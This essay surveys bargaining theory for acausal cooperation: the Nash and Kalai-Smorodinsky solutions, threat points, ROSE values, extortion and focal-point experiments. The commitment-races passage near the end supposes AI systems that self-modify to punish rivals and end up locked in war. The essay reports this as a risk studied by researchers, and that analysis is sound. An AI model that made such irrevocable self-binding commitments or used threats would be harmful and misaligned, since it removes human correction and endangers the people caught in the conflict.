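4. The real problem is the larger one with some deals removed. The outcome that gives each of them 1 is still available, so by independence the rule has to pick it here too.

People dispute the last step. Suppose no deal can leave Alice with more than 12. The Nash solution doesn't change, since it gave her only 11.31. Under Kalai-Smorodinsky, her largest possible gain falls from 2.5 to 2, and the outcome moves to x = 1.92, which leaves her with 11.16. This change is reasonable if an option that nobody takes can still strengthen someone's claim. Such options often do in face-to-face negotiations, because people point to what they could have asked for.

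Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, derived the Nash solution without this requirement. He replaced it with multilateral stability, a condition that generalises an idea of the economist John Harsanyi. If a rule picks an outcome for a group, and some members' shares are then fixed while the others apply the same rule to what remains, the others should get the same shares as before. Otherwise, a division could be fair for the whole group but unfair for some of its members under the same rule.

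An example illustrates the condition. Three people have 20 units to share, each values every unit equally, and the first can use at most 10. The Nash solution gives each of them 6.67. If the third person's share is fixed, the other two have 13.33 left, and the Nash solution again gives them 6.67 each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the three 4, 8 and 8, in proportion to their largest possible gains of 10, 20 and 20. But if the third person's 8 is fixed, the other two have 12 left and their largest possible gains become 10 and 12. The same rule then gives them 5.45 and 6.55, so the first person could fairly object to getting only 4 in the original division.

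Lensberg proved in *Stability and the Nash solution* (1988) that the Nash solution is the only rule that satisfies stability, efficiency, rescaling and the requirement that names don't matter. The efficiency requirement can be very weak: it is enough that a person deciding alone takes the best available option. Without any such requirement, the only other rule that qualifies is never to make a deal. Treutlein finds stability very appealing, and it does remove much of the force of the complaint about irrelevant alternatives. But stability doesn't constrain a pair considered on its own, so applying it to Alice and Bob means treating them as members of a larger group that uses one rule for problems of every size. That suits evidential cooperation in large worlds, where there would be many other parties, better than it suits a deal between two people.

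### What haggling would lead to

Another argument for the Nash solution starts from self-interested haggling instead of fairness. In a model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, two parties take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some chance that the talks end without a deal. (In another version, delay hurts them instead.) Each party therefore offers just enough that the other gains nothing by refusing.

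Suppose the chance of collapse is 10%. Each agent then gains slightly more by speaking first. If Alice speaks first, she proposes a deal in which she gains 1.38 and Bob gains 0.64. Bob accepts because refusing would give him a 90% chance of gaining 0.72 under his own proposal, and 90% of 0.72 is 0.64. If Bob speaks first, he proposes the deal in which he gains 0.72 and Alice gains 1.24, which is 90% of 1.38.

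Alice's proposal gives Bob 90% of what he would gain from his own, and Bob's gives Alice 90% of what she would gain from hers, so the two proposals have the same product of gains. As the chance of collapse shrinks, the proposals move towards each other along the frontier. Their products stay equal, so they can meet only at the point with the highest product. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky proved in 1986 that the outcome approaches the Nash solution in this way.

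It is less clear why this result should matter to people who can't make offers. Treutlein hopes that a theory of acausal bargaining would give similar results to the ordinary kind, and thinks that Oesterheld's work on programs that simulate each other points in that direction. Even so, the result depends on both parties facing the same risk or being equally impatient. The party that suffers more from delay gets less, which leads to a weighted version of the Nash solution, in which each gain is raised to a power that represents the party's bargaining strength. Alice and Bob never wait for each other, so the model gives no reason to choose either equal or unequal weights. The case for equal weights has to come from the requirement that names don't matter.

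Treutlein's last consideration is simplicity. "Maximise the product of the gains" is a short instruction, and he thinks many thinkers in many places would come across it early. That does not establish that they would settle on it.

### A price for utility

The Nash solution can also be understood through an exchange rate between Alice's utility and Bob's. It is the deal for which there is a rate at which both parties' gains have equal value and no other possible deal has a higher total value.

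Any deal that meets both conditions is the Nash solution. If Alice's gain is G, then by the first condition Bob's gain is also worth G at the price p, and the total is 2G. By the second condition, the gains in any other deal are worth at most 2G in total. Two numbers that add up to at most 2G have a product of at most G × G, so no other deal has a higher product of gains. Conversely, the Nash solution meets both conditions if the price is the ratio of Alice's gain to Bob's. For Alice and Bob, the price is 1.92, so Bob's gain of 0.68 is worth 1.31, the same as Alice's, and the total is 2.62. The total under equal gains is 2.60 at that price.

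The first condition of the Nash solution balances the two sides' net gains, after subtracting what each gave up. The comparison to supply and demand can wrongly suggest that the goods delivered must balance, as in ordinary bookkeeping. In the Nash deal, Alice produces 1.92 units of utility for Bob in her universe. At the exchange rate of 1.92, these are worth 3.69 units of her own utility, but Bob delivers only 3.15 to her.

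A real market price would give a different deal. At the efficient level of spending x, the exchange rate between their utilities is √(2x), and a competitive price would equal it. Alice supplies √(2x) units of Bob's utility, worth 2x at that price, and Bob supplies 5 − x units to Alice. These are equal at x = 1.67, where Alice gets 11.67 and Bob gets 3.65. Alice does better than in the Nash deal because she gets the full market price even for her first units of help, which take very little from her.

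In a mirror-image exchange, where both parties have the same resources and returns, the market and the Nash solution agree. In other exchanges, the argument from prices works only if the parties already accept that net gains should be equal in value, which is a view about fairness. The second condition is much easier to accept, since a deal that fails it at every price is wasteful. The market outcome isn't an obvious alternative either, because competitive prices make sense when each trader is too small to affect them, and here there is one seller and one buyer on each side.

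A market price depends on who supplies what, whereas the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules depend only on the utilities that the parties can reach together and on the default. Kıbrıs reports that critics have objected to cooperative game theory for this reason. Treutlein has a similar reservation about requiring that names don't matter, because this can mean treating two people alike when one contributes far more. He thinks that contributions should matter for fairness, and accounts for them by asking whether some of the parties would do better to leave and make their own deal.

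### The party with more to lose

Under the Nash solution, the division depends on how quickly each party's returns diminish. Kıbrıs's running example is a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t between 0 and 1. The Union's payoff is 1 − t. If the candidate's payoff is t, the Nash tariff is 1/2. If the candidate's payoff is instead √t, so that each increase in the tariff benefits it less than the last, the Nash tariff falls to 1/3. This happens because a party with diminishing returns is averse to risk. It would rather settle for a modest share than gamble on a large one, and a tough negotiator can exploit this.

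The Nash solution can give the poorer person the smaller share, even when both people have the same utility function and it has diminishing returns. Suppose two people whose utility is the square root of their income have to divide $900, and one has nothing while the other has a million dollars. The Nash solution gives the poorer person about $300 and the millionaire about $600, because the poorer person's returns diminish steeply over that range while the millionaire's hardly diminish at all. This is a counterexample to Usher's claim in *Three Papers on Bargaining* (2010) that the person with the smaller income gets the larger share under these conditions.

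This may be right as a prediction about hard bargaining, but it is difficult to defend as a principle for people who want to treat each other fairly. That gives someone like Bob a reason to look at other rules.

### The same fraction for everyone

The main competitor to the Nash solution grew out of a complaint about independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose Carol and Dan could each gain at most 100, and the Nash solution gives each of them 75. Then a new deal becomes possible that gives Carol 100 and Dan 70. They can also mix this deal with the old ones, so for any given gain of Carol's, Dan can now do at least as well as before. Yet under the Nash solution his gain falls from 75 to 70, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75.

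Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 that this shouldn't happen. Their requirement, individual monotonicity, is roughly that a party shouldn't end up worse off when the options expand in its favour. Under their rule Carol and Dan each gain 77 after the change, up from 75. Rachmilevitch notes in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* that, among two-party rules that are efficient, symmetric and unaffected by rescaling, only Nash's satisfies independence and only Kalai and Smorodinsky's satisfies monotonicity. The choice between them therefore depends on which of those two requirements one finds more convincing.

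Two people who both choose the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution could still arrive at different deals unless they agree on what counts as the largest gain each could have had. Kıbrıs considers only deals that leave nobody worse off than the default. Treutlein uses the best payoff among all feasible outcomes. Alice's ideal is then a gain of 5, when Bob spends everything on her, and Bob's is a gain of 4.47, when both universes spend everything on him. Under this definition, each gets 19% of their ideal gain, and x rises from 1.85 to 2.02.

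The narrower definition seems better. Suppose Alice had twenty units instead of ten. Her utility is linear and she was never going to give Bob more than a few units, so neither the gains open to them nor the Nash solution would change. But under the wider definition, Bob's ideal gain rises to 6.32, because it is now based on his receiving all twenty. The rule then moves x to 2.12 and cuts Alice's gain from 0.96 to 0.76, just because she owns more units that she would never have agreed to hand over.

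Treutlein prefers the Nash solution for other reasons. He disagrees with supporters of Kalai-Smorodinsky, who consider it fairer because a party with better options should do better. He thinks fairness between two people means splitting the gains equally or according to their power, and that an equal split makes sense only if something like money is worth the same to both. He also finds the further axioms that Kalai-Smorodinsky needs for three or more parties contrived.

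He has a more specific objection about players who share the same goals. Players 1 and 2 want the same thing and player 3 wants something else. With no deal, players 1 and 2 each have a utility of 2, because each benefits from the other's efforts, and player 3 has 1. Cooperation creates one extra unit, which can go to the shared goal or to player 3's goal, or to a mixture. Each player's largest possible gain is 1, so Kalai-Smorodinsky splits the unit in half, and the players end up with 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5. Treutlein thinks this is wrong, since two of the three players get only half of the surplus between them. The Nash solution counts the shared gain twice in the product. If g is the gain to players 1 and 2, it maximises g × g × (1 − g), which gives g = 2/3. They end up with 2.67, 2.67 and 1.33. (Treutlein's text has 2.3 for player 3, which must be a slip, because the gains would then add up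 to far more than the one unit available.)

If the rule should give each player equal weight, a party's share depends on how many players it counts as, and it isn't obvious how many players a civilisation is. Suppose Alice's universe contains two people with her goals who decide jointly how to spend the ten units. If they count as two players, the Nash solution maximises the square of Alice's gain multiplied by Bob's gain. The result is x = 1.65, with 11.70 for Alice's side and 3.63 for Bob, although nothing about their resources or wants has changed. The weights in Treutlein's model of many worlds avoid this problem, but only for people who agree on the prior and on what counts as one agent.

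### Putting utilities on a common scale

Some proposals keep the idea of maximising a sum but first put the utilities on a common scale. Their motive is a theorem of Harsanyi's, which implies that if a compromise utility function ranks one option above another only when it is better for someone, it must be a weighted sum of the individual utility functions. Every outcome on the Alice and Bob frontier corresponds to some weight on Bob's utility. The weight is 1.92 for the Nash solution, 2.03 for equal gains, and 1 for the raw sum. So one could choose the weight first and use it to determine the outcome.

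Oesterheld suggested choosing the weights so that everyone's weighted utility has the same variance, a measure of how widely it is spread across the possible outcomes. The philosophers William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued for this in 2020 by imagining people who vote by submitting utility functions and know nothing in advance about what the others want. Under fairly strong assumptions of this kind, equal variance gives every voter the same chance of changing the result. Equalizing variance also solves the problem of units, because multiplying Bob's numbers by 100 divides his weight by 100.

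Treutlein objects that the resulting compromise can leave someone worse off than with no deal. In his example, player 1 can give up 1 unit of utility to raise player 2's by 3. Player 2 can either act selfishly or lower player 1's utility by 3 and his own by 1. Both utilities have the same variance, so they get equal weight. Their sum is largest when player 1 makes the sacrifice and player 2 acts selfishly, which leaves player 1 with −1 instead of the 0 he would get with no deal.

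But player 1 couldn't have gained from any deal, because the selfish outcome was already the best possible one for her. Treutlein assumes elsewhere that everyone in the bargain can gain something, which would exclude this case. So the example shows that the method can produce a "compromise" where there is nothing to trade, but not that it spoils a trade that would have been good for both.

The Alice and Bob example shows this. Suppose we treat every way of splitting each person's resources as equally likely. The standard deviation of Alice's utility (the square root of its variance) is then 2.5 times that of Bob's, so Bob's utility gets a weight of 2.5. The weighted sum is largest at x = 3.125, where Bob gets 5 and Alice gets 8.75, which is 1.25 less than if she had been selfish. She should refuse this outcome, even though other outcomes would have left them both better off.

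The result also depends heavily on which options one counts. If each person could give either everything or nothing, the same method would assign Bob's utility a weight of 2.04. In the original problem, this weight gives x = 2.08. Alice then gets 10.83 and Bob gets 4.08, and both gain. To agree on a weight, Alice and Bob would first have to list the same options and assign them the same probabilities.

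Someone might reply that agents should choose a method before they know what position they will be in, and accept that it sometimes goes against them. Treutlein answers that even these agents have some prior beliefs about how they will fare, and will join only if they expect the method to be worth it. He concludes that it is better to pick an outcome directly and work out the weights afterwards. This seems right for two people who know their own situations. But it requires the agents to agree on the default first, which normalising by variance avoids.

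### Is there an answer at all?

Usher doubts that a bargaining problem has a solution which reasonable people could find, as all of this assumes. He asks what would make two people agree on any particular split of a sum of money, if they can have it only by agreeing. The Nash solution, he argues, takes the most important part for granted, because its symmetry requirement already implies that two people who value each dollar equally split the money fifty-fifty. The rest of the theory extends this norm from money to utility, so someone who doesn't accept the norm has no reason to accept the extension.

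He is equally dissatisfied with the models of haggling, which give a definite answer only because the theorist has decided who may make offers and when. Suppose the parties lose the money unless they agree at once, and one of them makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A purely self-interested responder will accept a tiny share, so the proposer takes nearly everything. In Rubinstein's model, where they take turns making offers, the split is close to even. The split therefore depends on the procedure, and in most real negotiations nobody imposes one.

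*Mysterious Bargaining* (Usher 2008), an older version of the paper, traces this doubt to the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that contracts outside perfect competition are inherently indeterminate and that the world longed for a principle of arbitration. Usher complains that later economists often assume they have such a principle. He cites Oliver Hart's theory of the firm, in which two cooperating companies split their verifiable surplus equally, and finds no explanation of why they would. He grants that people strike bargains all the time, but argues that our confidence that they will comes from experience and owes little to the theory.

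Usher wants to explain agreement by self-interest alone, as economists explain market prices. He says that if bargainers can be trusted to accept a fair split, bargaining is playacting, because there is no dispute left. This objection is less damaging for Alice and Bob than for a union and an employer, because Alice and Bob have no dispute to act out and need only the same idea of which split to settle on. An agent who follows evidential decision theory can also have a selfish reason to use a fair rule, if her using it is evidence that her partner does too.

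But the evidence could just as well favour some other rule. Under the folk theorem for dependency equilibria, Usher's indeterminacy also applies to agents who never meet. The axioms can't remove it and can only give Alice reasons to prefer one deal, which matter if Bob is likely to be moved by the same reasons. Neither has the kind of experience Usher relies on, since nobody has observed how an acausal bargain turned out.

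Usher's other worry about fair splits is that if people settle every dispute by meeting halfway, they can gain by inventing disputes. If I claim a third of your land and we split the difference, I get a sixth of it. A fair division of the gains therefore makes sense only between parties who already agree on what belonged to each before the deal.

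## Deciding what counts as no deal

So far, Alice has measured both gains from the selfish outcome, in which she gets 10 and Bob gets 3.16. Suppose Bob instead takes "no deal" to mean that neither of them spends anything, which is worth 0 to each. The Nash solution then maximises the product of their whole utilities, and x, the amount each universe spends on Bob, rises from 1.85 to 2.5. Bob gets 4.47 and Alice gets 10, the same as if she had kept everything. Replacing the Nash solution with the narrower version of Kalai-Smorodinsky changed x by only 0.002, so in this example x depends far more on what counts as no deal than on which of the two rules is used.

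Esteban and Sakovics describe the default in ordinary bargaining as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement. A strike would be one example. Alice and Bob hold no talks that could end in disagreement. As Treutlein points out, each of them only chooses an action based on beliefs about the other, so it is unclear what would happen without a compromise.

### Each for themselves

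The selfish outcome is a natural candidate for the no-deal outcome when utilities are additive across worlds, because it is then the only Nash equilibrium and the players can find it without predicting each other. Treutlein shows that it is also the only dependency equilibrium if the players' choices are independent, so Alice and Bob would reach it if neither's choice were evidence about the other's.

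Without additivity, there may be several equilibria that could serve as the no-deal outcome. Suppose Alice and Bob both want a proof of some theorem, and one proof anywhere is enough for both. In one equilibrium only Alice does the work, and in another only Bob does. Each would prefer the default in which the other does the work.

### Nash's threat point

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to situations in which threats can play a role. Each side first commits to what it will do if they reach no agreement. These two actions determine the disagreement point, which the Nash solution then uses to pick the deal. Both sides know this, so each chooses its no-deal action for its effect on the deal. The threat point is the disagreement point that results when neither side can improve its final share by changing its no-deal action.

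For Alice and Bob, the threat point is the same as the selfish outcome, because the worst either can do to the other is spend nothing on the other's goals, which is also the best selfish choice. The two defaults differ when one agent can harm the other more by departing from its own selfish choice.

Treutlein gives an example with two players, here called Frank and Grace. Frank's payoff comes first in each cell.

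| | Grace cooperates | Grace is selfish | Grace attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank cooperates | 4, 4 | 2, 5 | −4, 2 |
| Frank is selfish | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |

Without the last column, this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the only equilibrium, both agents are selfish and get 3 each. If that is the default, both cooperate in the Nash bargaining solution and get 4 each.

The threat point is instead −3 for Frank and 2 for Grace, the payoffs when he is selfish and she attacks. Compared with being selfish, attacking lowers her payoff by 1 and his by 6. If she chose selfishness as her no-deal action, her share of the deal would fall to 4. If he chose cooperation as his no-deal action, the default would be even worse for him, and his share would fall too.

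In the Nash solution measured from the threat point, Frank always cooperates and Grace cooperates only a quarter of the time. He gets 2.5 and she gets 4.75. (Treutlein lists the deal as 5.5 and 2.75, but those are the gains over the threat point.) Frank would have got 3 if both had been selfish, so the deal leaves him worse off.

This outcome can still be a dependency equilibrium. Suppose Frank believes that Grace will attack if he departs from the deal. He would then get at most −3, so he prefers the deal's 2.5. Suppose Grace believes that Frank will act selfishly if she departs. She would then get at most 3, so she prefers the deal's 4.75. Treutlein proves that beliefs like these can always support the Nash solution based on the threat point. If a player could do better by departing, that departure would also have been a better no-deal action for that player, so the threat point would not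 have been a threat point.

The result is troubling because Grace doesn't have to threaten anybody. Frank gives up half a unit because of a shared belief about what she would do if he refused. It doesn't matter whether she would want to attack, because a dependency equilibrium requires good reasons only for actions whose probability stays positive in the limit, and the probability of her attack shrinks to zero.

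Treutlein has two reservations about using the threat point. It assumes that bargainers can commit to acting against their own interest if talks fail, which humans often can't do credibly. It also rewards coercion, which he thinks rational agents should refuse to give in to. He expects threats to matter less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but doesn't rule them out. If imagined bargaining is relevant to agents who never bargain, imagined threats might be too.

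Using the threat point also gives people a reason to find new ways of hurting each other. Suppose Bob learns to produce something Alice hates, and each unit he spends on it lowers her utility by 1. His best threat is to spend three of his five units on it, which makes the default 7 for Alice and 2 for him. The Nash solution moves to x = 2, where Bob gets 4 instead of 3.84 and Alice gets 11 instead of 11.31. Bob gains without carrying out the threat. If each unit lowers her utility by 2, his best threat uses about 4.3 units. Bob again gains without carrying it out, and the deal leaves Alice with 9.55, less than the 10 she would get if both acted selfishly.

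### Defaults that resist threats

Diffractor (2022), in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, objects to this incentive in games where the players can pay each other money. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, note that when such games have two players, the major solutions with variable threats all coincide. The problem therefore affects all of them, including Nash's. If the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid some harm, and you acquire a way to inflict it but don't care whether you do, these solutions let you demand $500 for not using it.

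Diffractor blames the assumption that having more options never leaves a player with less, which is also one of Nash's axioms for the threat point. It fails in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. If your car was built without a steering wheel, a sensible opponent swerves. Once someone gives you a wheel, your opponent can demand that you sometimes swerve.

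Diffractor first suggests replacing the default with an equilibrium, so that each side's fallback is its best response to the other's. This again gives the selfish outcome for Alice and Bob, and it rules out the attack for Frank and Grace. But many games have more than one equilibrium, and the players would then have to bargain over which one to use.

A commenter on the post was uncomfortable with dismissing harsh fallbacks as not credible. An agent that chooses its whole policy in advance, as updateless decision theory recommends, may do best with a harsh fallback. Under Diffractor's rule, agents might also benefit from changing their own preferences before bargaining, so that hurting the other side became their best response. The commenter suggested using what actually happens when bargaining breaks down, but admitted that nobody observes the conflicts that people avoid. The suggestion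 is even harder to apply to acausal trade, where the parties never observe a breakdown.

Later in the series, Diffractor arrived at the ROSE value (random-order surplus extraction), which Treutlein recommends for further study. To find it, we imagine each player in turn having the first move, instead of fixing one default. If the numbers in Frank and Grace's table are dollars and the two can pay each other, the most they can make together is $8, when both cooperate.

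1. Frank moves first, and Grace then does whatever is best for her. If he is selfish, she would be selfish too and get $3. He can pay her $1 to cooperate instead, which leaves her with the same $3 and him with $4. If he cooperated, he could keep only $3, because she could get $5 of the $8 by being selfish.
2. Grace then makes a counter-offer. If they both cooperate, she will make sure that he gets his $4, and she will keep the rest of the $8, which is also $4.
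3. Now Grace moves first. By being selfish, she can extract $4 in the same way, and Frank gets the remaining $4. Attacking would be worse for her. Frank would then settle for −$3, but the most the two could make together would be −$1, so she could extract only $2.
4. The ROSE value is the average over the two orders, $4 each.

In general, if the largest possible total is M, and the players can extract S₁ and S₂ when each moves first, player 1's ROSE value is M/2 + (S₁ − S₂)/2. The threat-based solution would give Frank only $1.50 and Grace $6.50, because it starts from −$3 and $2 and splits the $9 gain equally. Under ROSE, Grace gains nothing by attacking, because her attack destroys at least as much of the total as it takes off Frank's price.

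More selective threats can still earn something under ROSE, but only a limited amount. Suppose Grace has a new way of being selfish that takes another $6 from Frank if he is selfish too, but nothing if he cooperates. If she moves first, he would cooperate and accept $2 of the $7 total, so she could get $5 instead of $4. The ROSE value then gives him $3.50 and her $4.50. Raising the penalty from $6 to $600 would gain her nothing more, since he already cooperates.

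Alice and Bob can't pay each other, and without money there can be several ROSE outcomes, but all of them pass one test. Both parties must do at least as well as if a coin toss decided who could dictate the deal, where the dictator must leave the other no worse off than with no deal. If the selfish outcome is the default, this coin toss is worth 11.25 to Alice and 3.82 to Bob. Both do at least that well only if x is between about 1.82 and 1.88. The Nash deal falls in this range, but the deal with equal gains, at x = 2.05, does not. The test rules out many deals, but it still depends on a default to limit what the dictator can take.

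### Extortion and trade

To refuse threats, Alice has to recognise them. Armstrong's post *extortion and trade negotiations* describes extortion as a sequence of choices. The extorter either leaves the default in place or makes a threat. The victim then surrenders or resists, and if she resists, the extorter either carries out the threat or doesn't. Her surrender must be the best outcome for the extorter, or he would have no reason to threaten, and it must be worse for her than the default. Carrying out the threat must also be worse for the extorter than either not carrying it out or the default.

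These conditions depend on the default. Suppose Alice helps Bob on the understanding that he won't make something she hates. If he wants it for its own sake and would otherwise have made it, the agreement leaves her better off than the default and is a trade. If he would make it only to extract her help, the agreement leaves her worse off than the default and is extortion, even though her help and his restraint may be the same in both cases.

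One way to define the default is to ask what Bob would do if he thought neither trade nor extortion was possible. This distinguishes trade from extortion, but Alice can't observe his universe, so she has to infer the default from what she believes about his goals. Some conflicts may have no clear default. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. Neither could leave the contest or ignore it, and without a clear default, extortion and brinkmanship were essentially the same.

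Threats are also harder to make without contact. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that whether a threat is feasible depends partly on how much it would harm the target and how much the threatener would lose by carrying it out. Ordinarily, the target hears the threat, and the threatener sees whether she gives in. In a fully acausal case, Alice would have to work out for herself that someone like Bob harms what she values unless she gives in, and Bob would have to predict whether she does. If he predicts that she never gives in to threats, making one would leave him worse off.

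Grace can get 4 by cooperating with Frank. If she threatens him and he gives in, she gets 4.75, but if he acts selfishly and she carries out the attack, she gets 2. The threat is worth making only if she thinks he is more than 73% likely to give in. If she knows he will never give in, threatening him leaves her with 2 instead of 4.

*[Stub] Extortion and Pascal’s wager* applies this reasoning to Pascal's argument that people should believe in God because of what they stand to gain or lose in the afterlife. It suggests responding to a god who offers heaven and ignoring one who threatens hell, even if that god exists. It also acknowledges that the rewards and punishments may be more like abstract facts about the universe than one side of a negotiation. Refusing to give in removes a reason for harm only if the harm was meant to make someone give in, so it won't stop a Bob who makes the hated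 thing because he likes it.

### Commitment races

A policy of never giving in, like a greedy demand, works best if others learn of it before they settle their own policies. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that this can push agents to commit too early. He is concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such an agent will threaten someone who is likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless its reputation matters enough.

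Suppose Alice irrevocably settles on x = 1.3, with no deal as the only alternative. If Bob works this out before settling on anything himself, he should agree, because he would get 3.22, slightly more than the 3.16 he gets by acting selfishly. Alice then gets 12.4. If Bob had settled on x = 2.4 first, Alice would have agreed and got 10.2, and he would have got 4.38. If both settle on their preferred value of x before thinking about the other, they have no deal.

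An agent commits "first" here if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, whether by observation or reasoning. Clock time would mean little for agents in separate universes. Kokotajlo thinks acausal bargaining makes the pressure to commit early worse, because many other agents may be working out your thoughts and acting on the result. You can't bluff them, and the longer you think before committing, the more of their commitments you may discover and submit to.

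The outcome can be much worse than no deal if the commitments include punishments. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies heavily. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into war. Alice and Bob would clash even over the 0.002 units that can separate the two solutions if their policies were rigid enough.

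One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this problem. Kokotajlo replies that they have an incentive to commit while they still know little, so they may be less wise when they commit than people who study the problem at leisure. Another objection is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He answers that people can't bind themselves for life by editing their own code, and that AI systems might be harder to retaliate against and less constrained by reputation. He said he held his claims weakly and was not certain that the problem is a big one.

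*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), at first advised agents not to simulate each other until they had committed. An agent that follows this advice can't discover the other's commitment and submit to it. But the solution assumed that both sides could think clearly about what to commit to. Its author soon became less certain of the solution, then reported a potentially fatal flaw in it. The remaining claim is that the proposal can prevent a small overlap in demands from escalating into disaster if both sides race.

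Another proposal is a mandatory delay during which agents can withdraw their commitments in response to what others have decided. This could help agents who can observe each other, but Alice and Bob would also have to predict each other's withdrawals. The discussion continued into April 2026, when CLR's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* referred back to Kokotajlo's post.

Alice's similarity to Bob gives her a reason not to race that Kokotajlo's agents may lack. If Bob reasons as she does, her decision to grab 12.4 before thinking about him is evidence that he is grabbing too, which leaves both with their selfish payoffs. Deciding to wait and look for a fair deal is evidence of a better outcome. This argument is weaker if Bob can predict her but doesn't resemble her, because he might then take advantage of her patience. It also requires their decisions about whether to race to be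 linked, not just their choices of a deal.

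## Whether strangers would settle on the same rule

If Alice and Bob both measure gains from the selfish outcome and both maximise the product of those gains, they don't need to negotiate. Each does the same calculation, and Alice gives 1.85 units while Bob gives 3.15. This works if each expects the other to use the rule, and believes the other expects the same of them.

A shared rule doesn't replace the decision link, but it tells Alice which deal Bob thinks he is in.

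### Meeting without arranging to

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who can't communicate often coordinate by choosing an option that each expects the others to choose. He called such an option a focal point, and thought any feature could single one out if people mutually recognised it as doing so. He informally asked 42 people to name heads or tails, where each would win if their answer matched a partner's. Thirty-six said heads, so two respondents chosen at random would have matched about three times in four. Heads is no better than tails, but people usually say "heads or tails" in that order, and everybody knows it.

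Schelling thought the same thing could settle conflicts. Isoni, Sugden and Zheng (2020), in *Focal Points in Experimental Bargaining Games*, retell his example of two army commanders who each want more ground but would both rather stop than fight. If one river lies between them, each may expect the other to stop there. The commander who ends up with less land accepts it because they have no other line where each expects the other to stop. Schelling also applied this to open negotiations with a deadline, because at the last moment nobody has time to reply and each side has to guess what the other will do, as Alice and Bob must from the start.

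Isoni and colleagues distinguish focal points that depend on labels, such as heads or a landmark, from those that depend on the payoffs, such as an equal split. Alice and Bob share no landmarks, language or currency, so any focal point they have must come from the structure of the problem.

Treutlein thinks that a simple bargaining rule based on plausible axioms could play this part, because others must be able to find a rule before one agent's use of it is evidence that they use it too. Economists have worked on bargaining for a long time, so he expects that they have already found the most plausible and accessible solutions, and that others who think about the problem are more likely to find these than any alternatives. He says in a footnote that the argument is informal. It assumes that if he looks for plausible axioms and finds some, the other agent will look too and find the same ones.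 He calls this a judgement of psychological plausibility, not based on an equilibrium analysis, and so far it could be tested only on humans.

### Hofstadter's friends and readers

Hofstadter's 1983 experiment, described in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), bears on whether people would take part at all, which is a separate question from which deal they would pick. Twenty of his friends each chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in their pairings with all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each, two defectors got $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator got $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have made $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected. Hofstadter told them that they were all about equally bright and asked them not to consult anyone.

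Fourteen players defected and made $43 each. The six cooperators made $15 each, and not all of them reasoned as Hofstadter had hoped. One tossed a coin. Another, the philosopher Daniel Dennett, said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. A third didn't want an international journal to name him as a defector.

Scott Buresh noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time. He assumed that he was typical and predicted six or seven cooperators, which was almost exactly right. Then he calculated that defecting would pay about three times as much against such a group, and defected. He had used his own inclination to predict the others' choices well, but he treated those choices as fixed when he made his own.

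Hofstadter thought this was a mistake. Whether he was right depends on how strongly Buresh's choice was linked to the others' choices. If Buresh expected 30% of the others to cooperate when he defected, he could expect to earn more by cooperating only if he thought more than 73% would cooperate when he did. People can be similar enough to predict one another's behaviour even when their choices are linked much less strongly than that.

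Hofstadter also ran a lottery for his readers. Anyone could enter any number of times by writing that number on a postcard, and the prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of entries. He guessed that about 10,000 people had thought about it seriously. Their best common policy would have been for each to roll a 6,667-sided die and send in a single entry only if one particular side came up, which would have given an expected prize of nearly $520,000. Instead, more than 2,000 people wrote in. 1,133 asked for one entry, 33 asked for a million, and 14 asked for a googolplex, which is 1 followed by a googol of zeros. Others filled their postcards with even larger numbers, and the prize shrank to nothing. Many of the people who sent huge numbers were sure they would win, even though many others had the same idea.

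The numbers people asked for also cluster at round values, which matters for focal points. In Hofstadter's table, 49 people asked for 10 entries, while only ten people in total asked for 4, 6, 8 or 9. Another 61 asked for 100 and 46 asked for 1,000. People favored these numbers without trying to match each other. But the numbers are round only in base ten, and readers who counted in twelves would have favored different ones.

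### When one side gets more

Later researchers paid people to coordinate. In one task from *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994), people tried to assign circles to squares on a grid in the same way as an unseen partner. Many studies since have confirmed that people are good at finding focal points when every match pays both players the same.

Strangers are much worse at coordinating when one player gets more than the other. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that even a tiny difference in payoffs can ruin coordination. In one game, anonymous pairs of students from the same class each chose X or Y and got paid only if their choices matched. When a match on either letter paid both players $5, 76% chose X, so a random pair would match 64% of the time. In another version, a match on one letter paid one player slightly more,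 and a match on the other letter paid the other player slightly more.

With payoffs of $5 and $5.10, a random pair would match only 38% of the time, less than the 50% they would get by tossing coins. Players who would earn more from X were less likely to choose it than their partners were, as if each were deferring to the other. The match rate was 46% with payoffs of $5 and $6, and 47% with $5 and $10. At these larger differences, most players chose the letter that paid them more.

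*Web Appendix to "The Power of Focal Points Is Limited"* gives the instructions for a similar question about Chicago. Two people each choose between going to the Sears Tower and going to the much less famous AT&T Building across the street. In the unequal version, meeting at one building pays the first player $100 and the second $110, and meeting at the other reverses the amounts. The Sears Tower is still just as famous, but choosing it now also means accepting a particular division of the money.

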